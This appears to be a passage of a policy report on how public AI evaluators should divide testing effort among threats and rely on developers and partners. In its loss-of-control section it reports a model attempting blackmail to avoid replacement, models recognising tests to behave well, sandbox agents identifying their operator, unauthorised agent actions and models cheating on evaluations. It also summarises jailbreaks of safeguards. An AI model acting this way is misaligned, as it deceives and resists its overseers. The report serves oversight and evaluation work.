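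The Amazon technique triggered government action even though it was not a universal jailbreak and so did not contradict the earlier red-teaming. Before testing starts, an evaluator should agree with the decision-maker on whether a narrow bypass would count as a failure.

Evaluators also need time to retest a model after its developer fixes the safeguards. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. If two testers each spent 40 hours on a model that had survived the automated search, and the evaluator reserved another 40 hours for retesting, the work would cost about $20,000 per model for one threat. Testing 12 models a year this way would take about 1,440 hours, or roughly 70% of one employee's time.

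A jailbreak can still be useful to evaluators after the developer has fixed the weakness it exposed. They can rerun it as a cheap test of whether a later update has reopened the weakness, although passing does not show that the model can resist new jailbreaks. The time it took to break the model also remains informative. AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks even after OpenAI had worked to fix the ones AISI reported.

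A finding also matters less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model discover it before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

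Anthropic made a similar argument about the Amazon report, which included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company said every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but an evaluator can check such a claim cheaply by giving weaker public models the same task.

Red-teaming an open-weight model's safeguards is rarely worthwhile, because attackers can remove them. Davies reported that such models were 15 times easier to break. An evaluator should spend the time on capability tests instead.

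The exception is a developer that tries to keep a dangerous ability out of the model by removing certain material from its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models but that further training might undo it. Experts can usefully test how much training it takes to restore the ability, because an attacker who downloads the model could do the same.

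## How should effort be divided among threats?

An evaluator should put most of its effort where testing would avert the most harm. To do this, it has to estimate how likely each threat is, how much damage it would do, and how often a test result would prevent that damage. All three estimates are poor for the worst threats, so it makes sense to keep a small team on every threat that could be catastrophic, even one that these estimates rank last.

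### What governments do now

In 2025 the EU AI Office invited contractors to bid to assess the most advanced models. The tender was worth €9,080,000 and had six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot. This table compares those values with British and American priorities.

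| Threat | EU tender | AISI | CAISI's budget request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | €2.0M | Priority, in a joint team with autonomous systems | Named |
| Chemical and biological weapons | €1.8M, also covering radiological and nuclear weapons | Priority, with its own team | Named |
| Loss of control | €1.8M | Priority, in a joint team with cyber | Not named |
| Manipulation | €1.2M | Priority, with its own team | Not named |
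| Wider social harms | €1.2M, including bias and threats to free speech | Priority | Not named |
| Other crime | No lot | Priority | Not named |
| Work not tied to one threat | €1.08M for software to test agents | Research on evaluation methods | Chinese models and overall AI progress |

The values come from a forum post by SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a page on the procurement site licitatia.ro, put the July 2025 call at €9.33 million, so some lots may have changed slightly.

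The EU splits its funding fairly evenly. The largest of the five lots for particular risks is 1.7 times the smallest, and loss of control gets as much as weapons. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sets similar tasks for all five. Contractors must model the risk in workshops, set thresholds, build private tests, brief the AI Office on new developments, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies when asked.

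The same budget buys less testing for weapons risks than for cyber risks. FAR.AI's consortium will carry out the weapons lot over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The lot's full €1.8 million would pay for roughly one laboratory trial like Active Site's. The same sum would cover many rounds of cyber testing, since an attempt at a hacking task costs about $10.

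The AI Office's staff may also lean towards cyber threats. More than 40 of its 140-plus employees work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not give a breakdown of its budget by threat in its research agenda. The team structure in the table comes from AISI's vacancies page, *Current openings*, which shows how the institute groups its work but not how many people are on each team. The agenda also mentions child sexual abuse material as an area AISI is starting to explore.

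In the American request, NIST asked for $17 million more for CAISI, as the center was then called, but did not say how much would go to each threat. It said the increase would speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors. Those goals may explain why the list includes Chinese models but not loss of control.

The AI Security Institute's published work focuses heavily on cybersecurity. Nearly all of its findings on token budgets and long agentic tasks come from hacking tests. In October 2026, the work featured on its home page was a cyber study, a study of political persuasion and a partnership with Google DeepMind.

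The number of publications on each threat is a poor guide to effort, because evaluators keep the most dangerous work secret. The AI Security Institute lists chemical and biological risks among its priorities, but its research agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science. In October 2024 the White House directed the US Department of Defense to develop classified tests of whether AI models could worsen biological threats. Some companies also withhold their biological tests, for fear that the questions would help an attacker. Cyber testing may look dominant partly because evaluators can safely publish more of it.

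### The case for catastrophic risks

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should first test for abilities that could help someone start a pandemic. Testing for every possible accident or misuse in biology would take too much effort. A toxin, or a pathogen that does not spread between people, can kill many people, but the harm has a natural limit. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading, overwhelms hospitals and forces governments into containment measures that do further damage.

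Pannu and colleagues put prevention ahead of response because a pandemic is so hard to stop. They also think a narrow focus protects science. If evaluators concentrate on a few abilities, such as making a virus more transmissible, developers can restrict those and leave most biological research alone. US policy on laboratory research already reserves its closest oversight for pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

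The proposal covers both chatbots and models trained on genetic sequences and protein structures. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on that kind of data. They also found that scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the abilities on their list of concerns with AI, which was designing viral variants that evade immunity. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes how models trained on genomes have since helped researchers generate new viruses that infect bacteria, which raised worries about applying similar methods to viruses that infect people.

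Catastrophes should come first for other reasons too. A society can recover from many billion-dollar losses and learn from each one, but it may not recover fully from a pandemic, and testing is one of the few ways to get evidence before the harm happens. Developers also have weaker incentives to prevent the largest harms. A company that is sued can pay for $1 billion of damage but not $1 trillion, so most of the larger loss would fall on everyone else.

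Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents than their approach does. They justify the difference by the scale of a pandemic. That scale is a good reason to care more about pandemics, but it does not show that a test would help prevent one.

Tests of the most dangerous biological abilities are also hard to check. To find out whether a model's design for a virus works, somebody would have to make the virus, which could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. The US government has asked for tests that use harmless stand-ins instead. Evaluators then have to judge how well success with the stand-in predicts success with the real thing.

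### The case for harms that already happen

Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes 2025 as the year this became a concrete problem, and cites estimates that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. AI accounts for only part of that damage, but an evaluator already has real attackers and victims to study, and a record of what the attacks cost.

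An evaluator can also check its work on cyberattacks more easily than its work on engineered pandemics. It can test a program that exploits a software flaw by running it. If it warns that criminals will soon use a model for a certain kind of attack, it can check that warning against the next year's incidents. But an evaluator that predicts a 0.1% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic could wait decades without learning whether the true figure was 0.01% or 1%.

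Software makers and network owners can also act quickly on cyber results, by fixing flaws and strengthening defences. AISI found that, on cyber tests, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A warning based on a new closed model therefore gives defenders a few months before anyone can download a model with similar cyber abilities.

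Estimates of catastrophic harm are easy to inflate. If an evaluator allocates money by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, any team can move up the ranking by making its worst-case loss estimate ten times larger, and nobody can prove the team wrong.

Observed harm is an incomplete guide to dividing effort because it comes from models that attackers have already had time to use, while an evaluator tests new ones. Ignoring AI hacking in 2023 because few criminals had used it would have been a mistake. Common harms also attract attention from security companies, insurers and the police, so a government test for them may add less.

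The dispute arises within biology and cyber as well as between them, though it is often described as one against the other. In cyber, Murray and colleagues' scenarios include both ransomware attacks on small businesses and the disruption of infrastructure. In biology, Pannu and colleagues rank pandemics above toxins. Evaluators should compare specific threat models rather than whole domains, because "cyber" includes both frequent crimes and possible catastrophes.

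### An example with two threats

Suppose an evaluator has one team and two threats it could work on. Threat A might be a type of ransomware attack, and Threat B an engineered pandemic. The value of testing is:

Value of testing = yearly probability × loss × chance that testing averts the loss

| | Threat A | Threat B | Threat B if more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly probability | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
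| Loss | $1 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance that testing averts the loss | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Value of testing | $30 million | $10 million | $100 million |

Testing for A is the better choice because it would reduce expected loss by $30 million, compared with $10 million for B, even though B's total expected loss is ten times as large. If B's probability is 1% instead of 0.1%, testing for B would reduce expected loss by $100 million, making B the better choice.

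Testing averts the loss only if the test detects the danger, somebody acts on the result, and the action works. For Threat A, the chances of these steps might be 75%, 80% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. For B they might be 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. If the evaluator persuaded a minister to commit in advance to acting on a bad result, the chance of action on B could rise from 20% to 60%. This would raise the overall chance for B to 3% and make testing for it worth $30 million, as much as testing for A, without any improvement in the test.

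Spending elsewhere in government can also make testing for a threat more valuable. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* announced a British laboratory that will use AI to strengthen resilience to biological threats, backed by up to £300 million from government and companies. If such a laboratory can use a warning from testing to develop a defence, biological testing becomes more valuable.

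With the original 1% chance of averting the loss, the two threats tie when B's yearly probability is 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave that as its median forecast for an outbreak of about this size before seeing the Active Site result. At the panel's later median of 0.2%, the expected benefit is $30 million for A and $20 million for B. The forecasts include laboratory leaks, so the probability relevant to AI testing is lower. Even so, a change of a tenth of a percentage point, well within the disagreement among experts, is enough to decide where the whole team works.

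### Asking experts

The usual response to uncertain numbers is to ask several experts and combine their answers. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. This is cheap compared with most tests. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for up to 50 sets of estimates each in each of two rounds, all for a single ransomware scenario. If each set took ten minutes, the work would take up to 150 hours and cost up to about $26,000 at IFP's rate.

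The outbreak forecasts vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%. If the loss were the same as Threat B's and testing had a 1% chance of averting it, testing would be worth between $0.5 million and $100 million, depending on the forecast.

Parry and colleagues found that the range of forecasts narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. This is encouraging, but people who see the group's answer may move towards it whether or not it is right. Most of these forecasters had also overestimated the trial's results before seeing them.

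Experts also make ordinary mistakes. In Murray and colleagues' study, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same estimate whether the model could solve easy tasks or very hard ones. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, so their views may not be typical.

An evaluator can learn more from experts by asking in advance how particular results would change their risk estimates. Parry and colleagues asked what the outbreak risk would be if half of the novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks in a future trial. The median answer was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% completed them. At a risk of 1.3%, testing for Threat B in the example would be worth $130 million, more than four times as much as testing for Threat A. The evaluator could decide now to move staff from cyber to biology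 if a trial produced that result, instead of arguing about it afterwards.

### Models that link test scores to harm

A quantitative risk model breaks a threat into parts that people can estimate separately. SaferAI, a nonprofit, has built several for cyberattacks. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench to the chance that an attacker successfully creates malware. Experts thought the models of the time helped attackers slightly, and a model able to solve the whole benchmark would help them meaningfully.

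Murray and colleagues extended the method to nine kinds of attack, using Cybench and BountyBench. For each one they estimate:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. The researchers first use threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each number for attackers without AI. Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. When a new model solves a harder task, the evaluator can use the experts' estimates to update its own estimate of the harm.

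Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, the same as for Threat A. If AI increases each of these four numbers by 20%, expected harm rises to about $207 million. An evaluator that looked only at the success rate would miss most of the increase. Murray and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They estimate that the best models of late 2025 already increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase across all nine.

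Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four numbers is twice what it should be, the total is 16 times too high. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers also had a language model play five experts. Its estimates of success rates were close to the human experts', but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were much lower. For the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in harm was in places more than ten times as large as the model's. A tenfold change in one number was enough to reverse the order of Threats A and B.

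Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, including decisions about how to divide a budget between cyber and biology. The models are more useful for comparing options within one domain, where many errors affect every option equally. An evaluator can also use them to find the source of a disagreement. The human experts differed much more about the number of attackers and the damage they would do than about their chances of success. More hacking tests would do little to settle how many attackers there are, so an evaluator might learn more from police data.

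This method will be harder to apply to biology, because there is no long record of engineered pandemics from which to estimate the risk without AI. The EU's contractors will still have to try, since the Commission asked for a risk model and thresholds for each threat, and SaferAI belongs to the consortium working on weapons. Another member, SecureBio, says it is building the biological tests and earlier won a similar contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). The EU and the US may therefore miss the same biological risks.

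An outside check on these methods need not cost much. The contract for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* was worth about £64,000, roughly 0.1% of AISI's annual funding.

### Reasonable worst cases

Governments already compare very different dangers in national risk registers. For each risk in Britain's register, officials describe a severe but plausible scenario, called the reasonable worst case, and score its likelihood and impact on five-point scales. An evaluator could do the same for AI threats, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals or the release of a contagious pathogen.

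This would make teams less tempted to inflate their estimates, because each would have to defend its scenario as plausible to people from other teams. Ministers also know the format, so they may be more likely to use the results.

However, officials leave the most extreme versions of an event out of a reasonable worst case, and those may account for most of the expected loss. A five-point scale also hides large differences. An attack that did $50 billion of damage and a pandemic that did $1 trillion might both get the top score for impact. A scenario could also score high on both impact and likelihood even if testing can do nothing about it. Reasonable worst cases are a good way to write threat models that everyone can compare, but the scores are too coarse to set budgets.

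### A minimum share for every domain

Since none of these methods gives reliable numbers, an evaluator can instead limit the damage from getting them wrong. Suppose that the team in the example could split its time, and that half of its time would capture 70% of the benefit of working on a threat full-time. This table shows the value of testing under three plans:

| Plan | If B's probability is 0.1% | If B's probability is 1% |
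| --- | --- | --- |
| All effort on A | $30 million | $30 million |
| All effort on B | $10 million | $100 million |
| Half on each | $28 million | $91 million |

If the evaluator puts all its effort into one threat and chooses wrongly, it loses $20 million or $70 million compared with the best plan. Splitting its effort keeps it within $9 million of the best plan, even if it doesn't know which probability is right.

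Giving each threat a minimum share of the budget also preserves skills. An evaluator that closes its biology team cannot reopen it in a month, because specialists are scarce and the remaining staff will not know which tests still work. If a model suddenly improves at laboratory planning, a team of two can at least run the existing tests, recognise a worrying result and ask for help.

The main objection is that small amounts of effort may achieve nothing. An uplift study run at half size, for example, has too few participants to detect anything. If half of the team's time produced only 20% of the benefit, the even split would be worth $8 million or $26 million, less than either of the other plans. Evaluators should therefore base the minimum on the smallest team that can do useful work, not on a percentage. A sensible minimum is enough staff to keep a screening suite current, run it on new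 models and read the results closely. Larger projects, such as uplift studies, should compete for the rest of the budget.

Minimum shares also add up to a large part of a small staff. Two employees on each of three threats would take six of the American center's estimated 22 staff. Covering all six of AISI's domains would take 12, leaving too few people for an urgent problem. Teams will also defend their share long after it stops being useful. A small evaluator should guarantee a minimum only for threats that could be catastrophic, which in practice are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It can cover other harms when somebody brings it a decision that a test would inform. Since tests of the newest models may stay useful for only six to twelve months, it should reconsider how it divides effort above the minimum at least twice a year.

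### Loss of control

The calculation used for Threats A and B works badly for loss of control. There are no past disasters from which to estimate a yearly probability. The chance that testing prevents the loss is just as uncertain, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over.

In the coding example from Kovařík and colleagues, a developer releases a model for 10,000 real jobs only if it writes no insecure code in 1,000 tests. A misaligned model whose goal is to write as much insecure code as possible, and which can tell tests from real jobs, will pass the tests and then write insecure code in all 10,000 jobs.

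If the model cannot tell tests from real work, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. Assuming the developer notices all the insecure code in the tests, the model's best strategy is to misbehave in about one of every 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. Making the tests indistinguishable from real work therefore cuts the expected number of sabotaged jobs from 10,000 to about four.

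AISI plans to test for three ways a model could hide bad behaviour. The model might misbehave so rarely that a short test misses it, wait until a date when testing has probably ended, or recognise the test and behave well during it. Companies have programmed ordinary products to do some of these things. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but HP later issued a software update that made the printers start rejecting them several months afterwards.

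An evaluator should first work on detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Such a model could hide its abilities and mislead the cyber and biology teams, so this work protects results in every domain, and all teams should contribute staff time to it. AISI is investigating several methods, including reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and examining its internal activity for signs of deception.

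The next priority is to test the safeguards on the assumption that the model is hostile. For example, AISI intends to test whether a model could plant security flaws in a developer's code without human monitors noticing. An evaluator can run this test without knowing whether the model would ever try this. AISI decides which failures to test using methods from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could have caused it. These methods produce a list of tests without requiring anyone to guess a probability.

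Tests of what a model chooses to do are the hardest to interpret, although a bad result is still informative. Kovařík and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4 believed that another model was about to replace it. In 84% of cases, it attempted blackmail by threatening to reveal an extramarital affair. A developer can act on that result, but a clean result would be much weaker evidence, since the model may have worked out what the testers wanted. Incidents in real systems, such as the unauthorised actions that AISI's agents took in July 2026, are valuable because nobody had designed them as tests of behaviour.

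A small evaluator can combine its work on loss of control with its work on cyber, as AISI does. A simulated network in which an agent tries to steal a model's weights is relevant both to criminals using AI and to a model acting on its own. But the evaluator should still assign at least two named people to loss of control, because cyber incidents happen every week and would otherwise take up all the team's time.

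## What can be left to developers, other agencies and foreign partners?

A public evaluator can leave a test to someone else if it can find out when the result is wrong. Much of the work meets that condition. Developers have far more compute than most government institutes, weapons laboratories know more about weapons, and partner institutes already run many of the same tests. The evaluator should run the tests that nobody else can or will run, and keep enough staff to check the rest.

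### What a public evaluator does best

Most of a government's classified knowledge of threats is held outside the evaluator. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The center adds access to models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part.

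A public evaluator's clearest advantage is in comparing rival companies' models on equal terms. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The American companies had switched off their system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. A company is unlikely to give a competitor access to a model without those safeguards.

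Anyone can test a foreign open-weight model, but few have a reason to pay for the tests a government needs. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards, or whether outsiders could hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI tested all three. The model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

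This work also depends least on a developer's goodwill. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it needed no permission and Z.ai never saw the questions. But attackers can download the weights too. Z.ai did hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

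### Reporting without a commercial stake

DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. In tests in April 2026, CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
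| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | Public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

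DeepSeek's report left out the last three benchmarks, where its model did much worse. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's score, so the problem was probably DeepSeek's choice of tests, not false scores. Models can learn the answers to public tests during training, which may explain part of the gap, but the hacking puzzles are public too. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

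CAISI has a political stake, though it has no product to sell. Its mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. The 2026 model assessments in NIST's list of the center's news are all of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a June order to stop publishing capability reports on leading models, and several of the assessments appeared after that order.

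The published findings do not all favour the United States. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on both cost and performance. The following spring, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI therefore appears to report its results honestly, even if politics affects which ones the public sees.

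Congress gets separate evidence from its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed attack plans.

### Developers' own tests

Leaving tests to developers saves the most money. They have the model first, pay for the compute and know how to get the best performance from the model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that its developer, Z.ai, recommends, the model's scores were 5% to 10% lower. IFP would leave most general capability tests to industry, but thinks the government should still run and review some as an independent check.

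A company has a reason to play down a danger, and its staff may also be honestly wrong. OpenAI's engineers knew of two flaws in one of its agent products but thought existing protections made them useless to an attacker. CyberScoop reported that, during work with NIST, researchers showed an attacker could combine the flaws with a known hijacking technique. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using.

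A government can make this kind of check only while the developer cooperates. In September 2026, Anthropic became the first developer to withhold a major model from AISI before launch when it held back Mythos 5.1, and it did not explain why, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An evaluator that relies on developers' tests should therefore ask for the raw results and transcripts in the access agreement, while it still has something to offer in return.

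### Specialist agencies

A small evaluator doesn't need its own nuclear weapons experts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, leads nuclear testing of AI models for the whole US government, according to DOE's *AI*. In April 2024, Anthropic became the first leading developer to have NNSA test a model in a Top Secret environment.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. They ran a preliminary test on hundreds of invented prompts, because NNSA could not share its secrets or Anthropic its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the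 harmless ones. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

The main risk of relying on a specialist agency is delay, because a late answer is of little use to an evaluator with 30 days of access. In its bid for modernisation money, described in TMF's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, NNSA gave limited AI infrastructure as a reason it could not evaluate models rapidly for nuclear threats.

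Agencies can also lack access to a model. According to IFP, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure from cyberattack still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in the voluntary testing framework, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Two months earlier, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

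Specialists may have conflicts of interest too. The national laboratories that help NNSA test models use the same companies' models in their own research, so they could be reluctant to lose a partner. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* raises the security concern that these partnerships spread sensitive data among more organisations, some with weaker protection.

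IFP expects the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy to help build chemical and biological tests. The evaluator still needs someone in each field who can ask for the right test and judge the results.

### Contractors

DualChem shows how a contractor can help. Scale AI and the center agreed to work together in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Experts compiled 600 questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes, and people with doctorates reviewed the questions. Scale then tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop, so the test isn't saturated. Models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

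The arrangement is a cooperative research agreement, which lets a US federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not money. Scale therefore presumably paid its own costs, perhaps about the $0.4 million spent on the Virology Capabilities Test.

In return, Scale gets a chance to win more work. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in other fields. The prospect of more work gives Scale a reason to present the first test as a success. One of its researchers described DualChem as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but only a study with human participants could measure that.

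Scale kept the questions private so that models could not have seen them. But testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, and Scale has now tested about 30 models. An evaluator could protect itself by holding back some of the questions so that the contractor never runs them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has also launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data.

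Time is a bigger problem. DualChem took 20 months from agreement to release, and tests of the newest models may stay useful for only six to twelve months. An evaluator that uses contractors to build tests should order each replacement before the current test saturates.

### Partner institutes

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. In their most recent published joint test, they evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The institutes published their results on July 23, giving defenders a few days' warning.

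UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never ran arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models did on an average of 20 tasks. On AISI's simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

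By working with AISI, CAISI got results from AISI's simulated network without building its own. However, a joint test is only one piece of evidence, because both institutes rely on the same tasks. The network has no active defenders, so both could misjudge how the model would do against a defended one. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited them to a few cyber tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

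Separate tests of GLM-5.2 provide a better check. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier. This is consistent with AISI's tests, which used its own tasks and found a gap of four to seven months. Two institutes could save money by each leading on different threats and duplicating tests only for the models that worry them most.

A partner may also lose its access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. AISI might then have to rely on American results, which the administration could choose not to share.

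### Shared tools

In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running tests, and has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations and a toolkit for containing agents. CAISI ran its agentic tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's built-in agent and rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect for its tests of GLM-5.2. If shared software saves a person-week per benchmark, the software would have saved CAISI about $60,000 in staff time, at IFP's rate, on the nine benchmarks it ran on DeepSeek.

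If many institutes use the same agent, though, they may all underestimate a model in the same way. CAISI tends to report lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators do, and attributes this to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. An evaluator can check for this problem by rerunning a sample of failed tasks with the developer's scaffold.

Models might also learn to recognise the software. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A model that recognised a shared test environment could behave well in tests at every institute that used it. Institutes can share the underlying software and still vary the details that a model sees.

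### When to repeat a test

An independent repeat is most valuable when a single result would decide a release. In the earlier example, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 was worth $26.5 million per model. Suppose a developer runs that test, and weak elicitation or selective reporting turns one in five results that should be flags into clearances. The test is then worth only $11.2 million. A repeat that recovered the correct results would add $15.3 million, far more than the cost of running an existing test again.

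Repeating a developer's test exactly would add almost nothing if the evaluator already knew that the developer had run and reported it properly, but a different test of the same danger could still help. Repeating GPQA-Diamond confirmed that DeepSeek had reported its score correctly, but only CAISI's other tests showed how far behind the model was.

An evaluator without enough staff to repeat everything can check a random sample. Suppose it oversees 12 models a year and repeats the deciding test on three of them, without telling developers in advance which ones:

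| Policy | Repeats per year | Value added per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the test on every model | 12 | $15.3M |
| Repeat it on a random quarter, with no change in developers' behaviour | 3 | $3.8M |
| Repeat it on a random quarter, with developers hiding half as many flags | 3 | $9.6M |

Most of the value in the last row comes from deterrence, which depends on consequences for developers that the evaluator catches. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can respond by refusing access next time. A random check would also miss three out of four models, so it is a poor substitute for a full repeat when one model is especially worrying.

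Spot checks suit large batches of routine results better. If a developer reports N results, of which k are misleading, and the evaluator repeats m of them at random, then:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − k, m) ÷ C(N, m)

If 4 of a developer's 40 test results are misleading, an evaluator who repeats 8 of the tests, chosen at random, has a 61% chance of finding at least one misleading result. If only one is misleading, the chance is 20%. Spot checks of this size will therefore often catch a careless developer but usually miss a single crucial error.

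An evaluator can also reread a sample of transcripts, which needs no compute. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so even an honestly reported score may be too high. The same approach works for uplift studies, which are too slow to repeat before a release. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, reread the notebooks from the Active Site trial.

Small differences between repeats of a test are normal. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The evaluator and the developer should agree beforehand on how large a gap would need an explanation.

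### Making developers pay

Laws can move some of the cost of testing to developers. The EU's AI Act already does this for evaluations of systemic risks, and its Code of Practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of advanced models to undergo yearly independent audits.

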